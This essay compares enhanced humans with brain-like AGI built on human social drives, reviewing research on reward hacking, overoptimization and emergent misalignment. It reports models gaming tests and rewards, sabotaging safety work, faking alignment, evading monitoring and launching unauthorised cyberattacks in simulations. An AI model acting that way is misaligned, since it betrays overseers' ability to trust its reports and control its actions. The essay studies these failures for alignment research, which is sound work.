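Two of the five failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks did more to prevent dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was low cost to the patient. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, and many patients would gladly pay more than that to avoid one. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions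 before infections were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it was politically damaging, which the proxy reward didn't measure.

In the other four cases, larger networks did no harm. An agent that earned reward in Riverraid by surviving without shooting flew better as its network grew and collected more points, although a few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start. In another version of the game, longer training lowered the true reward, but larger networks did not. So whether a flawed reward fails under a stronger learner depends on whether the learner can find a strategy that satisfies the reward by sacrificing what the reward leaves out.

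### Why a larger policy made no difference in one experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) got a different answer for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A language model's reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model, called the policy, against the imitations.

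The policy's score from the stand-in first rose and then fell, even as its score from the imitation kept rising. One way to optimise is to have the policy write many answers and let the reward model choose the best. For this method the stand-in's score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original policy would have written. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping, much as an evolved appetite responds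 to engineered food.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, halving β to 0.05 moves the peak to d = 10 and doubles its height to 5. More preference data also helped. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters, however, hardly affected over-optimisation. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but the d at which its true score peaked and the gap between its two scores were almost the same.

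The two papers seem to disagree about whether a larger learner makes a flawed reward more dangerous, but they tested larger learners in different ways. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points. Pan and colleagues let each network find whatever strategy it could, and the small networks could not learn some of the strategies that larger ones could. Gao's policies had also learned from human text and demonstrations before they received any reward, whereas Pan's agents learned from scratch. Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may only change how often a policy gives answers it could already give, in which case a larger policy imitates people better without searching any harder for flaws in the reward.

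They also compared only two policies, which differed fivefold in size. They say that none of their models was powerful enough to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.

According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), optimising against a learned reward improves performance only up to a limit, which depends on how many human comparisons the reward was learned from. Performance grows roughly with the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This formula fitted well across the model sizes tested. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the limit by only about 41%. A fixed reward would therefore eventually stop being a useful guide, even if it had worked well before.

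### Reward hacking in current language models

Some later experiments support the finding that increasing a policy's size doesn't make a flawed reward much worse, but it didn't remove the flaw either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The same weak model graded all three, and a panel of much stronger models checked its grades. All three policies earned similar grades in training, and the panel rated the larger ones' answers higher. But the share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size.

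*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, but a reward based only on outcomes still pushed the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, in the wrong direction. A better reward helped at every size, though the largest model's hacking rate was still 11.9%.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a pattern more like Pan's. Hacking became substantial only above a certain model size, with rates of 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. It appeared only in models that, when probed, also showed a working knowledge of how the evaluator could be fooled.

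These results are compatible if ability affects reward hacking in two ways. A more capable model can more often do the task properly, so it has less need to cheat, but it is also better at finding exploits that take skill. Which effect is larger would depend on whether the honest solution or the exploit is harder to find. *SpecBench* (2026) illustrates the first effect. Nearly all the coding agents it evaluated passed the tests they could see, but weaker agents did much worse on hidden tests of the same program. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger agents, though never zero.

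The models in SpecBench were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't hold the reward fixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring any general effect of size from such comparisons. It considers two closely related DeepSeek models more suggestive. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while a version with much more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. In this pair, the amount of reinforcement learning seems to have mattered more than size.

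Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests of agents in 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a low rate matters because agents have many opportunities to cheat in ordinary work. At 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, the institute that Soares runs, reports that agents sometimes cheat after being told not to, even while mentioning the instruction in their reasoning.

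The low rates are good for users, but they are weak evidence for anchoring because the reward doesn't stay fixed while the model improves. Developers look for loopholes in it and close them. The designers of a social-instinct AGI could do the same only as long as the AGI allowed it.

### Whether hacking spreads to other misconduct

Learning to cheat on coding tests might change what a model values more generally, which is a bigger worry than the cheating itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety work, cooperate with hackers and pretend to be better aligned than it was.

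When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by roughly 75–90%. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding hacking increased the other misconduct. The model earned reward for much the same cheating either way, but the instructions changed whether cheating broke a rule, and the model had presumably learned from human text what else rule-breakers tend to do.

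Training on reward hacking doesn't always lead to the same degree of broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, although an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed up Anthropic's experiment outside a company's own training environments and, as their title indicates, found only some of the effect. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless hacks also became willing to hack when it required serious harm, but notes that the models may have realised they were being tested.

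In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained one of Anthropic's larger models on 80 environments that they knew had loopholes. In simulations, the model then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to get a better score, interfered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. It had carried out no such attacks before this training. But the model seemed well aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no misconduct that would earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it had a goal of self-preservation or was pursuing reward beyond the task at hand.

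This suggests that the model had learned to try to satisfy whoever was grading it, which is roughly what over-sculpting would produce. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures such a motive by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader liked a certain style of code and the developer disliked it. In the second copy's documents, their preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies used the style. If the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the model would be following the grader by 40 percentage points.

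Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during capabilities training and before any safety training. The reward process was shaping the model's motives as well as its skills. Later versions followed the grader more, and their honesty depended more on whether they believed the grader rewarded it.

Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the situations it was trained in. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas it was trained in, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. Designers of a social-instinct AGI would need this kind of generalisation, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would last in a far more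 capable model.

### Agents that share each other's distress

None of these rewards resembles sympathy. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, came closer with homeostatic agents, which have to keep an internal variable such as energy within a certain range. Each agent has a drive, a number that grows as its energy moves away from the target, and it earns reward by bringing that number down:

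reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

Their first task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent can eat food or pass it to a partner that can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at each step, an agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of dropping to low. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

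An agent's drive is 2.94 higher when its energy is low than when it is high. A well-fed agent whose drive depends only on its own energy gains nothing by passing food to its partner and takes a 10% risk of going hungry, which raises its drive by an average of 0.29 on the next step, so it should always eat. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. With that change, feeding a hungry partner lowers the total by 1.47 (half of 2.94), much more than the 0.29 that the risk adds.

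They compared four kinds of agent: one with no connection to its partner, one that could see its partner's energy, one whose drive was coupled to its partner's, and one with both. Only the two kinds with coupled drives reliably learned to share. Agents that could only see their partner's energy did no better than those with no connection, which resembles Byrnes's description of sociopaths who understand other people without caring about them. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), also found that sharing depended on coupling.

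In a second task, the agent had to carry food along a corridor. In one version, it also had to infer its partner's energy from five numbers that stood in for a facial expression. The same fixed rule produced both agents' expressions, so the agent could learn to read its partner's expression by practising on its own. The table gives the average number of steps a run lasted in the final test.

| Kind of agent | Trained to read expressions | Not trained to read them |
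|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Coupling was clearly beneficial, although the results with it varied a lot between runs. Better information also seems to have improved the help agents gave. In the first task, agents with coupling alone gave out food indiscriminately, while those that could also see their partner's energy passed food mostly when the partner was hungry. This is weak evidence that a learner with a suitable drive may help more skilfully as its understanding of others improves.

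Helping also appeared in a third task, where both agents moved around an open field and one sometimes had an accident and couldn't move until its partner fed it. But Yoshida and Man trained new agents for each task, so they didn't test whether an agent that had learned to help would still do so in an unfamiliar situation. They also didn't test whether more capable agents would still help. The main layers of their networks had 16, 32 or 64 units, depending on the task, and they never tried a larger network on the same task.

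The agents also couldn't evade their sympathy by ignoring their partner or reducing the weight on the partner's drive, and they could make the partner look well fed only by feeding it. A more capable agent might learn to change the partner's expression and leave it hungry. Learning to read others by practising on oneself works here because both agents express their energy in the same way, which wouldn't be true of a person and a machine without a human body.

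*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines another small network, which can help a partner called Toad. The unit that produces helping takes input from "mirror" units, which respond to Toad's distress much as they do to the network's own, and from units that distinguish between the two. The weights on its mirror inputs total about 0.055, compared with about 0.035 for the self-preservation unit. These weights suggest how the network produces helping, but they don't show whether a larger network would keep helping. In a related line of research, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), by Haibo Tong and colleagues, cites a brain-inspired model of empathy applied to a rescue task.

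A better test of the shared claim would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could keep Yoshida and Man's coupling fixed, enlarge the network a thousandfold, and add an action that changes the partner's expression without feeding it. If the largest agents still fed their partners, that would be direct evidence that a simple social drive can keep guiding a learner's behavior as its network grows.

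### From language models to brain-like AGI and enhanced people

A language model learns to predict human text before it receives any reward, so it starts reinforcement learning with detailed information about how honest and dishonest people behave. Reward then makes some of that behaviour more likely. A brain-like AGI would start without this training and would have to learn its desires from reward. Byrnes attributes the mostly decent behaviour of today's language models to their imitation of people.

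This difference makes it hard to apply the evidence on spreading misconduct to brain-like AGI. A brain-like AGI that hadn't learned from text to associate cheating with sabotage might never do so. It would also lack the decency that language models learn by imitation, which keeps most of them from misbehaving most of the time. Pan's agents are more like a brain-like AGI in one respect, because they learned everything from reward, and they were the ones whose behaviour changed abruptly with size. However, they were tiny and had nothing like a human understanding of the world. Language models may become more like a brain-like AGI if developers keep adding reinforcement learning, since the comparison of DeepSeek's models and the results on o3 both suggest that more of it increases the reward's influence on behaviour.

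One of Byrnes's readers would prefer a world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus to one ruled by a randomly chosen person. If that reader is right, machines can acquire decent values from human culture without innate social drives. Acquiring values this way would be an alternative to social-instinct AGI rather than evidence that its drives would work.

The failures under flawed rewards are weaker evidence about enhanced people than they first appear, because Pan and colleagues made their rewards flawed on purpose, while no programmer wrote the human drives. But from other people's point of view, those drives are also a proxy, since sympathy usually leads people to help, just as a high average speed usually means short journeys. The motorway experiment shows that such a link can hold for weaker learners but break for stronger ones.

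Gao's results suggest another possible problem, because better reward models did more to prevent over-optimisation than any feature of the policy. Enhancement would improve a person's cortex but leave their steering subsystem unchanged. Human sympathy has an advantage over the rewards in these experiments, though, because in Byrnes's account it relies on the learner's own picture of what others feel. Someone who understood people better would base their sympathy on better information, just as the agents that could see their partner's hunger fed their partner at better times. But a clever person's rationalisations could also distort that picture.

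An enhanced person, like a language model but unlike Pan's agents, would also have absorbed a great deal of human culture before becoming powerful. We can't tell from these experiments how much that would help at the level Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Nobody knows how to convert a tenfold increase in a network's size into standard deviations of human intelligence, so it isn't clear whether seven standard deviations would be more like the fivefold increase that made no difference to Gao's policies or the much larger increases that changed how Pan's agents drove.

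## Differences between an enhanced person and an engineered mind

How far a result carries over between people and machines depends on their other differences. Because of these differences, Byrnes can't rely on his easy safety argument, which is that a machine within the human range will behave as people do. He expects to need the hard argument, which requires a full theory of how drives and experience produce values.

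Even if the easy argument worked, it would prove less than it seems to. The human range includes Emmy Noether, but also people who feel no sympathy, so a machine within that range would behave like some person, though not necessarily a good one. Byrnes has told a reader that he uses human kindness as proof that kindness is possible, not as a claim about how common it is. That may be enough for a designer, who needs only one good template and an understanding of what makes it good. Enhancement requires more, because most enhanced people, or at least enough to restrain the rest, would have to stay kind. If one enhanced person in ten became dangerous, the enhancement programme would be in serious trouble, but designers could still try to copy the other nine.

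The theory that the hard argument needs would have to cover upbringing as well as drives. Byrnes points to children who grew up in Romania's orphanages with little human contact. British families adopted some of them in the 1990s, and in 2017 Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported that those who had spent more than six months in an institution still had more social and attention problems as young adults than other adoptees. Presumably most of them were born with ordinary drives. A machine's early experience could be much stranger than theirs. Byrnes thinks inspecting the machine's internal workings and testing it in a closed environment would provide further evidence, but he doubts this would be enough without the theory.

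A greatly enhanced person would also be outside the human range, but the hard argument would be easier to make for them because its theory would mainly have to explain how great ability affects an otherwise human mind. A theory about the machine would also have to cover its other differences from people and any interactions between them. Greater ability could change other parts of a person's life, though. A child who could out-argue her parents at five wouldn't have an ordinary childhood, and she might have no real peers unless the programme produced many such children at once.

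### What each difference does to the inference

The table compares a social-instinct AGI with someone enhanced by germline engineering.

| Feature | Enhanced person | Social-instinct AGI | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the drives | Inherited, unless the method disturbs them | A partial copy, deliberately edited | A machine may fail because of the copy |
| Body and childhood | A human body and about 20 years among people | Perhaps neither | People may succeed because of these |
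| Jump in ability | Up to about seven standard deviations | No known ceiling | Success with people covers only the smaller jump |
| Speed of thought | Close to normal | Perhaps 100 times faster | A machine gets less human contact per thought |
| Copying | Every person is different | Exact copies | A machine's flaw is in every copy |
| Self-modification | Slow, and needs other people's help | Possible by editing code | A machine could lose good drives sooner |
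| Dependence on others | Needs food, company and trade | Might come to need nobody | People may behave well because of this need |

Most of these differences make the machine's situation harder. If a machine succeeded because of its drives, that would therefore be encouraging for enhancement, whereas success with enhanced people would still leave the machine's designers with many things to check. If enhanced people went wrong despite having a body, a childhood and a need for company, a machine without these would probably do no better. A machine's failure would be weaker evidence against enhancement, because its circumstances might have caused the failure rather than its drives.

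Dependence on others may be the most important difference. One of Byrnes's readers argued that people refrain from harming one another largely because they need other people to survive and because those who do harm usually get caught. The reader cited colonial rule in Africa as an example of what happens when neither restraint applies. Byrnes broadly agreed. If the reader is right, much of everyday human decency is no evidence of how an agent that could manage alone would behave. An enhanced person would still need farmers and doctors, at least until they or their colleagues automated those jobs.

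Copying a mind changes the kind of risk as well as its size. Among a thousand enhanced people, we might expect ten psychopaths, and the other 990 people could stop them. But if a machine design has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a thousand copies of it have a 99% chance of all being safe and a 1% chance of all being dangerous, with no safe copies to oppose them.

An emulated person would be like an enhanced person in drives and childhood, but like an engineered mind in speed, copying and self-modification. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that emulations would still raise some of the same concerns as AGI, especially about extreme differences in power and new technology. It adds that getting an emulation running without dangerous long-term personality changes would probably be hard. Results from emulations would therefore mostly be evidence about engineered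 minds.

### Whether enhancement leaves the drives alone

The inference from people to machines also assumes that enhancement raises ability and changes nothing else. Geneticists can partly test this by measuring genetic correlations, which show how far the same gene variants influence two traits. A correlation of 1 means the genetic influences on both traits are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means variants that raise one trait tend to lower the other. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues estimated these correlations for intelligence using data from about 270,000 people.

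A standard formula from animal breeding predicts how much a second trait changes when selection acts only on the first. If the two traits are equally heritable, it is:

change in the other trait = genetic correlation × change in intelligence

Benson-Tilsen's example of a genome ten standard deviations above average on the genetic score raises intelligence by about 3.3 standard deviations. The formula then gives these results:

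| Trait | Genetic correlation with intelligence | Predicted change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | −0.36 | −1.2 |
| Depressive symptoms | −0.27 | −0.9 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.21 | −0.7 |
| Autism | 0.25 | +0.8 |

For a diagnosis, the change is in a person's underlying tendency to develop the condition. Suppose 2% of people are autistic because their tendency is above some threshold. Raising everyone's tendency by 0.8 standard deviations would put about 11% above it. Autism often affects how people attend to faces and voices, where social learning begins in Byrnes's model, so selecting for intelligence alone could alter the social drives that enhancement is supposed to leave in place. Autism is not a lack of concern for others, though, and many autistic people are scrupulous about fairness. The other three changes look welcome, but nobody has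 tested whether the formula holds for genomes so far from ordinary ones.

Data on 4,506 adults and 10,981 children fit the pattern for schizophrenia. Adults with higher genetic scores for intelligence had lower odds of psychosis (an odds ratio of 0.89), and children with higher scores had lower odds of psychotic-like experiences (0.83). But Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P* notes that the genetic score for schizophrenia rises with the score for years of education, so parents who chose an embryo at low risk of schizophrenia might also be choosing one with a lower score for education. Both findings can be right because staying in education takes more than intelligence. In 2021 Perline Demange and colleagues separated the genetic influences on education into a cognitive part and everything else, and only the non-cognitive part was associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia.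 Researchers have education records for far more people than have taken intelligence tests, so a programme might use education as a stand-in for intelligence. Its side effects would then differ from those of selecting for intelligence directly.

The evidence on bipolar disorder is also mixed. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that psychiatric geneticists have suggested the disorder may be associated with above-average intelligence and creativity, so selecting against it might reduce creativity. But in the same 15,487 adults and children, the genetic score for bipolar disorder was unrelated to any of the cognitive abilities measured.

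Present-day embryo selection is too weak for any of this to matter much. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that a clinic scores each embryo from a round of IVF and transfers the one with the best score. Companies such as Orchid already sell this for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Choosing the best of ten embryos for intelligence might add five IQ points, which would raise the rate of autism in the example from 2% to about 2.5%, and stronger enhancement would have larger side effects.

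Selectors could prevent a known side effect by choosing genomes that raise intelligence without changing the other trait. If their scores were accurate and the genetic correlation were 0.25, this would reduce the gain in intelligence by only about 3% (it is multiplied by √(1 − 0.25²), or 0.97). But selectors would need a score for the trait they wanted to protect, and nobody has one that predicts compassion well. Natural selection had hundreds of thousands of generations to adjust human drives as the cortex grew, whereas engineers might have only one or two.

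A brain implant can change an adult's values after they have formed, even though it doesn't alter the genome. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man whose brain stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With the stimulator off, he was rational but bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

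The doctors could compare the same man with and without the device, which nobody can do with an edited embryo. An implant that improved reasoning and avoided the brain's reward circuits would therefore test the shared claim better than germline engineering would. If an engineered generation turned out badly, it could take decades to find out whether their drives had changed.

### Millidge's case that people would be harder to align

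Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that enhanced people would be harder to align than AGI, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. He imagines an industry that produces ten million enhanced people a year at about $100,000 each, or a trillion dollars in total. Society would soon depend on their decisions, so they would pose much the same alignment problem as AGI, but the tools for solving it would be worse.

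His main argument is that developers have more control over a machine than anyone would have over an enhanced person. They know the machine's learning algorithm and reward function, even if they can't interpret everything it has learned. They choose its training data, and they can read some of its internal states without its noticing, whereas people know when they are in a brain scanner. If a machine goes wrong, developers can restore an earlier version and train it differently. They can also run many copies from the same starting point to find out which change made the difference. Each experiment on people would take about 20 years, and parents can't restore a child to an earlier version. Developers also have to align only one set of weights, because all the copies are the same, whereas each enhanced person would need to turn out well individually.

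Millidge adds that we already know people have selfish drives, that some are skilled at deception, and that power tends to corrupt them. He asks what anyone could decently do if one in ten of a generation became brilliant sociopaths. He concludes that if we can't align machines we designed and fully control, we have no hope of aligning enhanced people.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because people might start much closer to acceptable values and need less correction. The earlier illustrative calculation shows how much good tools would have to achieve. It gave enhanced people a 0.50 chance of keeping acceptable values and a social-instinct AGI 0.275. Suppose developers test each machine, discard any that fail, and retrain until one passes. If each attempt has a probability p of being good, and the tests catch a fraction c of the bad machines without rejecting any good ones, then:

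chance that the machine that passes is good = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

In that example, p is 0.5 if the shared claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Tests that catch 77% of bad machines raise these chances to 0.81 and 0.19. The claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the average is 0.50, the same as for enhanced people.

So Millidge's tools could make up for a worse starting point, but only if the tests were good and developers remained in charge. Millidge accepts that retraining a machine until it seems aligned may only teach it to fool its developers. But he is right that the tools make machines much better subjects for experiments than people. Before anyone built a powerful AGI, researchers could train thousands of weaker ones with the same drives and see which stayed kind. Supporters of enhancement could learn from the results even if they never wanted to build an AGI.

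His scenario also involves far more people than Benson-Tilsen or Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and IQs that might reach the 300s. A small, carefully chosen group of researchers would give society more time to notice a problem. Millidge expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years and the first children to need another 20 to grow up, and he considers this delay an advantage.

### Drives and culture

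Millidge also argues that human brains have no special access to good values. He thinks the morals we most want an AI to have come mainly from culture and reach each generation through language. Societies need cooperation to survive, so they teach people to share and keep promises even when people's innate rewards favour doing otherwise. His best example is utilitarian concern for everyone's welfare, which almost nobody held before the eighteenth century but some people now feel deeply because they have read and talked about it so much. A language model can learn these morals from the same texts.

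Byrnes agrees that language models take in culture by learning to predict it, but maintains that people take it in because their innate drives make them want to. He adds that the need to cooperate may explain why cultures teach kindness, but it wouldn't make an AGI care about humans if the AGI didn't already.

Studies of twins provide some evidence for Byrnes's side. In 1990 Thomas Bouchard and colleagues compared identical twins raised apart with identical twins raised together. On a personality questionnaire, the average correlation between twins was .50 for those raised apart and .49 for those raised together, so growing up in the same home seems to have made no difference. However, nearly all of these twins lived in a few rich countries, and personality isn't the same as moral belief. Byrnes accepts that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his life among the Yanomami of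 the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals. People's drives may influence which values they adopt from those their culture makes available.

People with psychopathy grow up with the same moral teaching as everyone else, and many can recite it, so culture alone isn't enough to make a human behave decently. Today's language models have no innate social drives and mostly behave decently, so culture may be enough for a system that starts by imitating people. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of machine people will build. Byrnes expects future systems to rely less on imitation. He also expects competition to make them more determined and more willing to bend rules, because an agent that works alone among hostile people can't give in easily to pressure.

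Drives may matter more the longer an agent thinks. Another of Byrnes's readers guessed that, after a day's reflection, Byrnes's moral judgements would be closer to those of the language model Claude Opus 4 than to those of most people. But the reader thought that after very long reflection, most people would probably end up closer to Byrnes than the model would, because they share most of his innate rewards. The reader put only 70% on this. Still, the possibility means that good behaviour by today's models doesn't establish how they would judge after much longer reflection, and both proposals are about minds that would reason much further than anyone has so far.

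If Millidge is right about culture, the drives are no longer the main reason to trust either an enhanced person or a social-instinct AGI. We would then learn little about people with a good education from a failure of the machine's drives. Evidence about whether cultural values survive much better reasoning would still apply to both, and Millidge sees no reason to expect those values to survive. He points out that an AI whose values had gone wrong wouldn't regard this as a mistake, and neither would our descendants if theirs had. If we trust future people's values simply because they arrived at them, he sees no reason not to do the same for machines.

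If Byrnes is right, the innate drives still matter, but success with enhanced people would be evidence in favor of a social-instinct AGI only if the AGI also had a culture to absorb and a motivation to absorb it.

### Introspection as a stabiliser

An enhanced person's values might also stay stable because the person could notice them changing and resist. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that few people keep their values steady because few try, and even fewer understand how reward works in their own brains. It proposes an implant that regularly translates the implant's signals back into the brain's own patterns of activity, so that the user could keep noticing their thoughts as their abilities grew. According to the essay, nobody yet knows what algorithm would do this.

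Ordinary introspection is a weak starting point. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people for their opinions on moral questions, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the wording of two of the statements they had just rated. When the participants read their answers back and explained them, 69% failed to notice at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. More intelligent people might notice more reversals, but they might also be better at inventing reasons.

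A person who notices a change in themselves may still be unable to reverse it. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* gives the example of someone with clinical depression, who knows they no longer enjoy the things they used to and wants to enjoy them again. Its author expects people with access to their own neural settings to do better. One reader thought the most important thing to look for in candidates was a record of keeping promises to their own disadvantage when they expected no reward. The author agreed, but knew of no principled way to select for that. The same reader suggested leaving behind an earlier version of oneself to examine each modification and undo it if necessary, but only an emulated person or a machine could do this.

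If introspection keeps enhanced people's values stable, their success would be weak evidence that drives alone can do so, and it should not reassure designers who copied only the drives into a machine. The failure of such a machine would also be less worrying for people who could monitor themselves. But introspection can only keep values stable, not make them acceptable, so something else must explain why the values were good to begin with, probably drives, upbringing and careful selection of candidates. If enhanced people examined a dangerous conclusion with full self-awareness, traced it to their own compassion and endorsed it, that would be bad news for both proposals.

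A machine could eventually have better introspection than any person, since it could read a complete record of its own computations. If introspection is what matters, an enhanced person and an engineered mind might become more comparable again, depending on how well each understood itself.

### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, questions whether a safe AI needs motives like ours. He is answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that machines built with current methods will have alien drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a future humans would find worthless. Carlsmith thinks this may well be true of an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. But he would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks the motives of such AIs can be somewhat wrong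 without causing disaster.

He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI might still refuse to deceive its developers when it mattered, just as two honest people can disagree about odd cases and both be trustworthy. He compares refusing to lie to recognising cats, which image classifiers do well on most new photographs even though they make mistakes that no human would. Making the future as good as possible is more like searching for the most cat-like image possible, which is riskier because the search may find exactly the images that the classifier gets wrong.

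Carlsmith uses "human-like" to mean built from human concepts. On this definition, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have human-like motives if it understood paperclips as we do. His argument therefore bears only indirectly on copying human drives. If Carlsmith is right, a small error in the machine's idea of honesty would be less dangerous than one in its idea of happiness, because the machine would act on honesty by refusing to lie, whereas Sympathy Reward would lead it to maximise happiness. But an error in Approval Reward itself could still leave the machine wanting only to look honest.

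If slightly inaccurate copies of human drives usually worked, engineers could blame fewer failures on small inaccuracies, so a machine that failed would be stronger evidence against enhancement. Success would be weaker evidence if the machine's refusals came from training it to follow instructions, because it might then have refused whatever its drives were like.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that any of this is safe. An AI that works towards a distant goal might find a harmful plan that none of its refusals covers, or the goal might outweigh them. It might also pretend to have good motives during training. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which couldn't easily take over, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent AIs with alien drives. Part of his optimism comes from how well today's models behave in new situations, but those models learned human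 concepts from human text. A brain-like AGI that learned mainly from reward might not acquire those concepts as early.

If he is right, the failure of enhanced people would still count against social-instinct AGI, but not against AI alignment in general, because an instruction-following machine doesn't rely on human drives. Carlsmith also notes that the usual argument that an AI needs exactly the right values applies to people. Any two humans want slightly different things, so if every small difference became disastrous in a powerful enough mind, an enhanced person would be a danger to everyone else. He accepts that machines may differ from us far more than we differ from one another. But anyone who would trust an enhanced stranger already accepts that some differences in values are safe, and has to explain why the differences between that stranger and an AI with a good copy of human drives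 would be too large.

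## Consequences for choosing between enhancement and brain-inspired alignment

Dividing effort between enhancement and social-instinct AGI protects against failure less than it seems to, because both rely on the shared claim and so tend to fail together.

### What a second strategy adds

In the earlier example, the shared claim has an even chance of being true. If it is true, enhanced people fail to keep acceptable values with probability 0.2, and the machine fails with probability 0.5. If it is false, these rise to 0.8 and 0.95. The chance that both fail is therefore:

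(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05 + 0.38 = 0.43

If the two were independent, it would be the product of their overall chances of failure, 0.5 × 0.725, or 0.36.

In the example, a funder who supports only enhancement has a 0.50 chance of success. Adding social-instinct AGI raises the chance that at least one strategy works to 0.57. An approach with no connection to human drives would add as much with a chance of success of only 0.14 (0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07), about half the 0.275 for social-instinct AGI. So people who already support enhancement may gain more from a less promising alternative, as long as it would fail for different reasons.

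The link also affects which work is most useful within each strategy. The table shows the effect of work that raises one of the four chances of success by 0.1.

| Chance of success that improves | Work that might improve it | Gain in the chance that at least one strategy works |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, if the claim is true | Copying the drives more accurately | 0.010 |
| Enhanced people, if the claim is true | Making sure the method leaves the drives alone | 0.025 |
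| Machine, if the claim is false | Monitoring and correcting its behaviour | 0.040 |
| Enhanced people, if the claim is false | Good institutions and upbringing | 0.048 |

Better copying adds the least because it helps only if the shared claim is true, and in that case enhanced people will probably succeed anyway. Good institutions add nearly five times as much because they help when drives aren't enough. But the table leaves out the cost of each improvement and assumes that enhanced people arrive before a powerful AGI.

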